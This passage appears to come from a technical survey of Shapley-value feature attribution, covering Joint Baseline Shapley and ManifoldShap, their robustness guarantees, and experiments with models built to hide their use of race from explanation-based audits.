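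They chose the model so that the cancellation would be exact. Its average output is infinite, so it has no finite marginal Shapley values for comparison. Neither detail matters much. Capping the output at a high level would make the average finite and leave f × p unchanged for all ordinary inputs.

The problem also occurs with a much simpler model, one that outputs 1 for everyone. There is nothing to explain, and the model's marginal and conditional values are all zero. But its Joint Baseline credits add up to p(x) − p(x′), which is negative for anyone more unusual than the baseline. Adding 1 to every output of any other model doesn't change how it compares applicants, but by linearity it adds these same credits to the model's explanation.

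Yeh and colleagues' results on photographs support the objection. They removed pixels from highest credit to lowest and recorded how quickly the output fell. A lower score means the method ranked influential pixels higher. Joint Baseline Shapley did best when the output measured was f × p, scoring 0.207 against 0.27 for a single baseline and 0.348 for the conditional surrogate. The single baseline did best on f itself, scoring 0.504 against 0.549 and 0.556 for the other two. Yeh and colleagues suggest that their method highlights pixels that affect both the prediction and the density.

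The density also causes a practical problem with images, because it is tiny when most pixels have baseline values. Yeh and colleagues therefore set v(S) to zero whenever fewer than 80% of the pixels were known, so a pixel could receive credit only when most of the image was already known.

### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, leaves the model's outputs unweighted and discards unrealistic inputs altogether. The analyst chooses a region Z of realistic inputs and computes

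v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ].

This is the model's average output over inputs inside Z after setting the known features. The definition allows the real-world features to influence one another. If setting some inputs doesn't change the distribution of the others, as Janzing and colleagues assume, the analyst can use marginal sampling, discard the spliced inputs that fall outside Z, and average the model's outputs on the rest.

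She can draw new splices until enough of them fall inside Z. Alternatively, she can keep all the splices and use a classifier ĝ, which estimates whether each one is inside:

v(S) ≈ average of f × ĝ / average of ĝ.

Both averages use the same splices, so this method needs no more model runs than a marginal calculation. It also doesn't need a separate conditional distribution for each coalition. But if nearly all the splices fall outside Z, the answer depends on the few that remain.

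ManifoldShap weights realistic inputs differently from a conditional calculation. If age is the only missing feature and every age is realistic for someone with a high income, ManifoldShap fills in age as a marginal calculation would, even if most people with that income are older.

The credits add up to the prediction minus the model's average output over the real data in Z. An unused feature gets no credit if it doesn't affect whether an input lies in Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove this for regions that limit each feature to its own fixed range. But if such a region contains all the data, it also contains every splice, so marginal sampling was already safe. ManifoldShap then discards nothing and gives the marginal values.

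When two features are always equal, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the average output in Z is 0.5 when neither feature is known. If either feature is known to be 1, the only splice left in Z is (1, 1), so v rises to 1. Each feature gets 0.25 under both f and g, as with conditional values.

### Choosing the realistic region

Taufiq and colleagues suggest using the region that includes every input whose density exceeds some threshold ε. Because densities vary widely between data sets, they recommend choosing ε so that the region contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. This region has the smallest volume of any that contains at least that share.

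The analyst can estimate the density with a variational autoencoder or by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each data point and adds up the bumps. Kernel estimates improve with more data, but slowly when there are many features. According to the formula Taufiq and colleagues give, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature and 11 times as much with ten. They also consider training a classifier to recognise unrealistic inputs directly.

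A small change in the threshold can determine whether an unused feature gets credit, and an auditor could defend either choice. In the table of 100 rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1) together make up 98% of the data, and each mismatch makes up 1%. If the region has to contain 98% of the data, it excludes the mismatches, and under model f the unused feature x₂ gets 0.25, half of the credit, as does x₁. If the region has to contain 98.1%, it must include both mismatches, since they are equally common. It then contains every possible input, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets nothing.

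Two further tests by Taufiq and colleagues show more gradual effects. In one, x₂ is the sine of x₁ with a little noise, and the model returns x₁. When the region included everything, ManifoldShap gave x₂ no credit. As the region shrank to 90%, 85% and 80% of the data, the values for x₂ spread further from zero, and at 80% they were no longer centred on zero.

In the other test, the researchers increased the correlation between two normally distributed features while the region always excluded the least dense 1% of the data. ManifoldShap usually gave the unused feature credit closer to zero than conditional Shapley values did. But at a correlation of 0.99, the realistic region was a thin strip and the two methods gave very similar results.

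### What ManifoldShap protects against

Taufiq and colleagues call a value function T-robust on a region if v(S) differs by at most Tδ for every coalition S whenever two models differ by at most δ inside the region, however much they differ outside it. ManifoldShap meets this definition with T = 1 on any region that contains Z, because it averages only outputs inside Z. When Z is defined by a density threshold ε, ManifoldShap is also strongly T-robust in Yeh's sense, with T = 1/ε. Lowering ε enlarges Z but weakens this second guarantee.

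They also prove that marginal, conditional and Joint Baseline values are not robust on any region that omits some of the data. For conditional values, this is less serious when the model's output is bounded. Suppose the region contains 99% of people, and someone adds K to the model's output for everyone else. The average output changes by K/100, which can grow without limit only if K can. If the model outputs a probability, K can be at most 1, so the average can change by at most 0.01.

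ManifoldShap gets its extra protection by ignoring the model's predictions for real people outside Z. It also can't explain those predictions, because its definition requires the input to lie inside Z. If Z contains 99.9% of the applicants, the one in 1,000 who are lighthouse keepers might all be outside it. A model could then treat them very badly without changing anyone's explanation.

Taufiq and colleagues also show that no other robust method of this kind fills in the missing features from a distribution closer to the interventional one, as measured by total variation distance. Many distributions are equally close, because the probability removed from unrealistic inputs has to go to realistic ones, and the distance is the same whichever ones receive it. ManifoldShap shares it out in proportion, which is a natural choice but not one that the result requires.

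### Experiments with ManifoldShap

In their main simulation, Taufiq and colleagues used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned x₁. They compared this model with an altered one that also depended strongly on x₂, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. They explained both models' outputs for 500 inputs and counted how often x₂ ranked first.

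For the original model, x₂ never ranked first with unrestricted interventional values. It ranked first for 4% of inputs with ManifoldShap, about 20% with the random version of Joint Baseline Shapley, and more than 30% with conditional values. For the altered model, x₂ ranked first for more than half of the inputs with interventional values but only about 10% with ManifoldShap, the lowest rate of the four methods. ManifoldShap was therefore slightly less accurate than interventional values on the original model, but it avoided most of the errors that the alteration caused in them.

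These figures use the original model's interventional values as the correct answer. By that standard, any credit for x₂ is an error, including the credit that conditional values assign by design because x₂ carries information about x₁. The experiment shows how closely each method approximates interventional values, but it doesn't show that interventional values are preferable.

A second experiment used the COMPAS and Communities and Crime data sets. For inputs inside Z, the deceptive models relied on a sensitive feature, which was race in COMPAS and the percentage of white residents in Communities and Crime. Outside Z, they relied on two extra columns that the researchers had added and made to correlate with the sensitive feature. On both data sets, the marginal, conditional and Joint Baseline explanations ranked one of the extra columns first more often than the sensitive feature. ManifoldShap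 ranked the sensitive feature first for most of the 500 people or communities tested and gave the extra columns no credit.

The zero credit suggests that the estimated region did not take the extra columns into account, and so included some defendants who could not exist. In the COMPAS data, an extra column could be 1 only for African American defendants. A region that excluded every impossible combination would have excluded defendants of other races with a 1 in that column. Knowing that the column was 1 would then have revealed the defendant's race, and the column would have received credit. The result therefore seems consistent with the opening argument that an explanation cannot both ignore all unrealistic inputs and give unused features no credit.

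The test also favoured ManifoldShap because the explanations used the same region Z that determined where the deceptive models changed their behaviour. An auditor would have to estimate her own region without knowing the one the models use. If her region were larger, some of her splices would receive the harmless outputs. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method is robust only to changes outside Z, and Mase and colleagues point out that no one can reliably tell exactly where the support of a distribution ends.

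Taufiq and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the density estimate by estimating the density with autoencoders trained for different lengths of time. The data had 50 features, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair. The model depended only on x₁ inside a region containing 99.9% of the data, but strongly on x₂ outside it. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which each method ranked x₁ first.

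| Density estimate | Squared error of the density estimate | ManifoldShap | Joint Baseline, random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passes through the data | 395.1 | 79.9 | 17.5 |
| 50 passes | 220.0 | 78.5 | 15.0 |
| 200 passes | 63.7 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| Exact density | 0 | 81.0 | 13.1 |

ManifoldShap's results hardly changed, because it depends only on whether the density is above the threshold. The random version of Joint Baseline Shapley did badly even with the exact density, so estimation error was not its main problem. In a similar test with 100, 200 and 500 features, ManifoldShap still ranked x₁ first for more than 80% of inputs. Conditional values did so for less than half, because they split the credit among a growing number of correlated features.

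The errors in the table came from autoencoders with too little training, and the threshold always depended on the share of the data to include. An estimate that consistently rated one kind of unrealistic input too highly would be more dangerous, because a deceptive model could give harmless outputs for those inputs.
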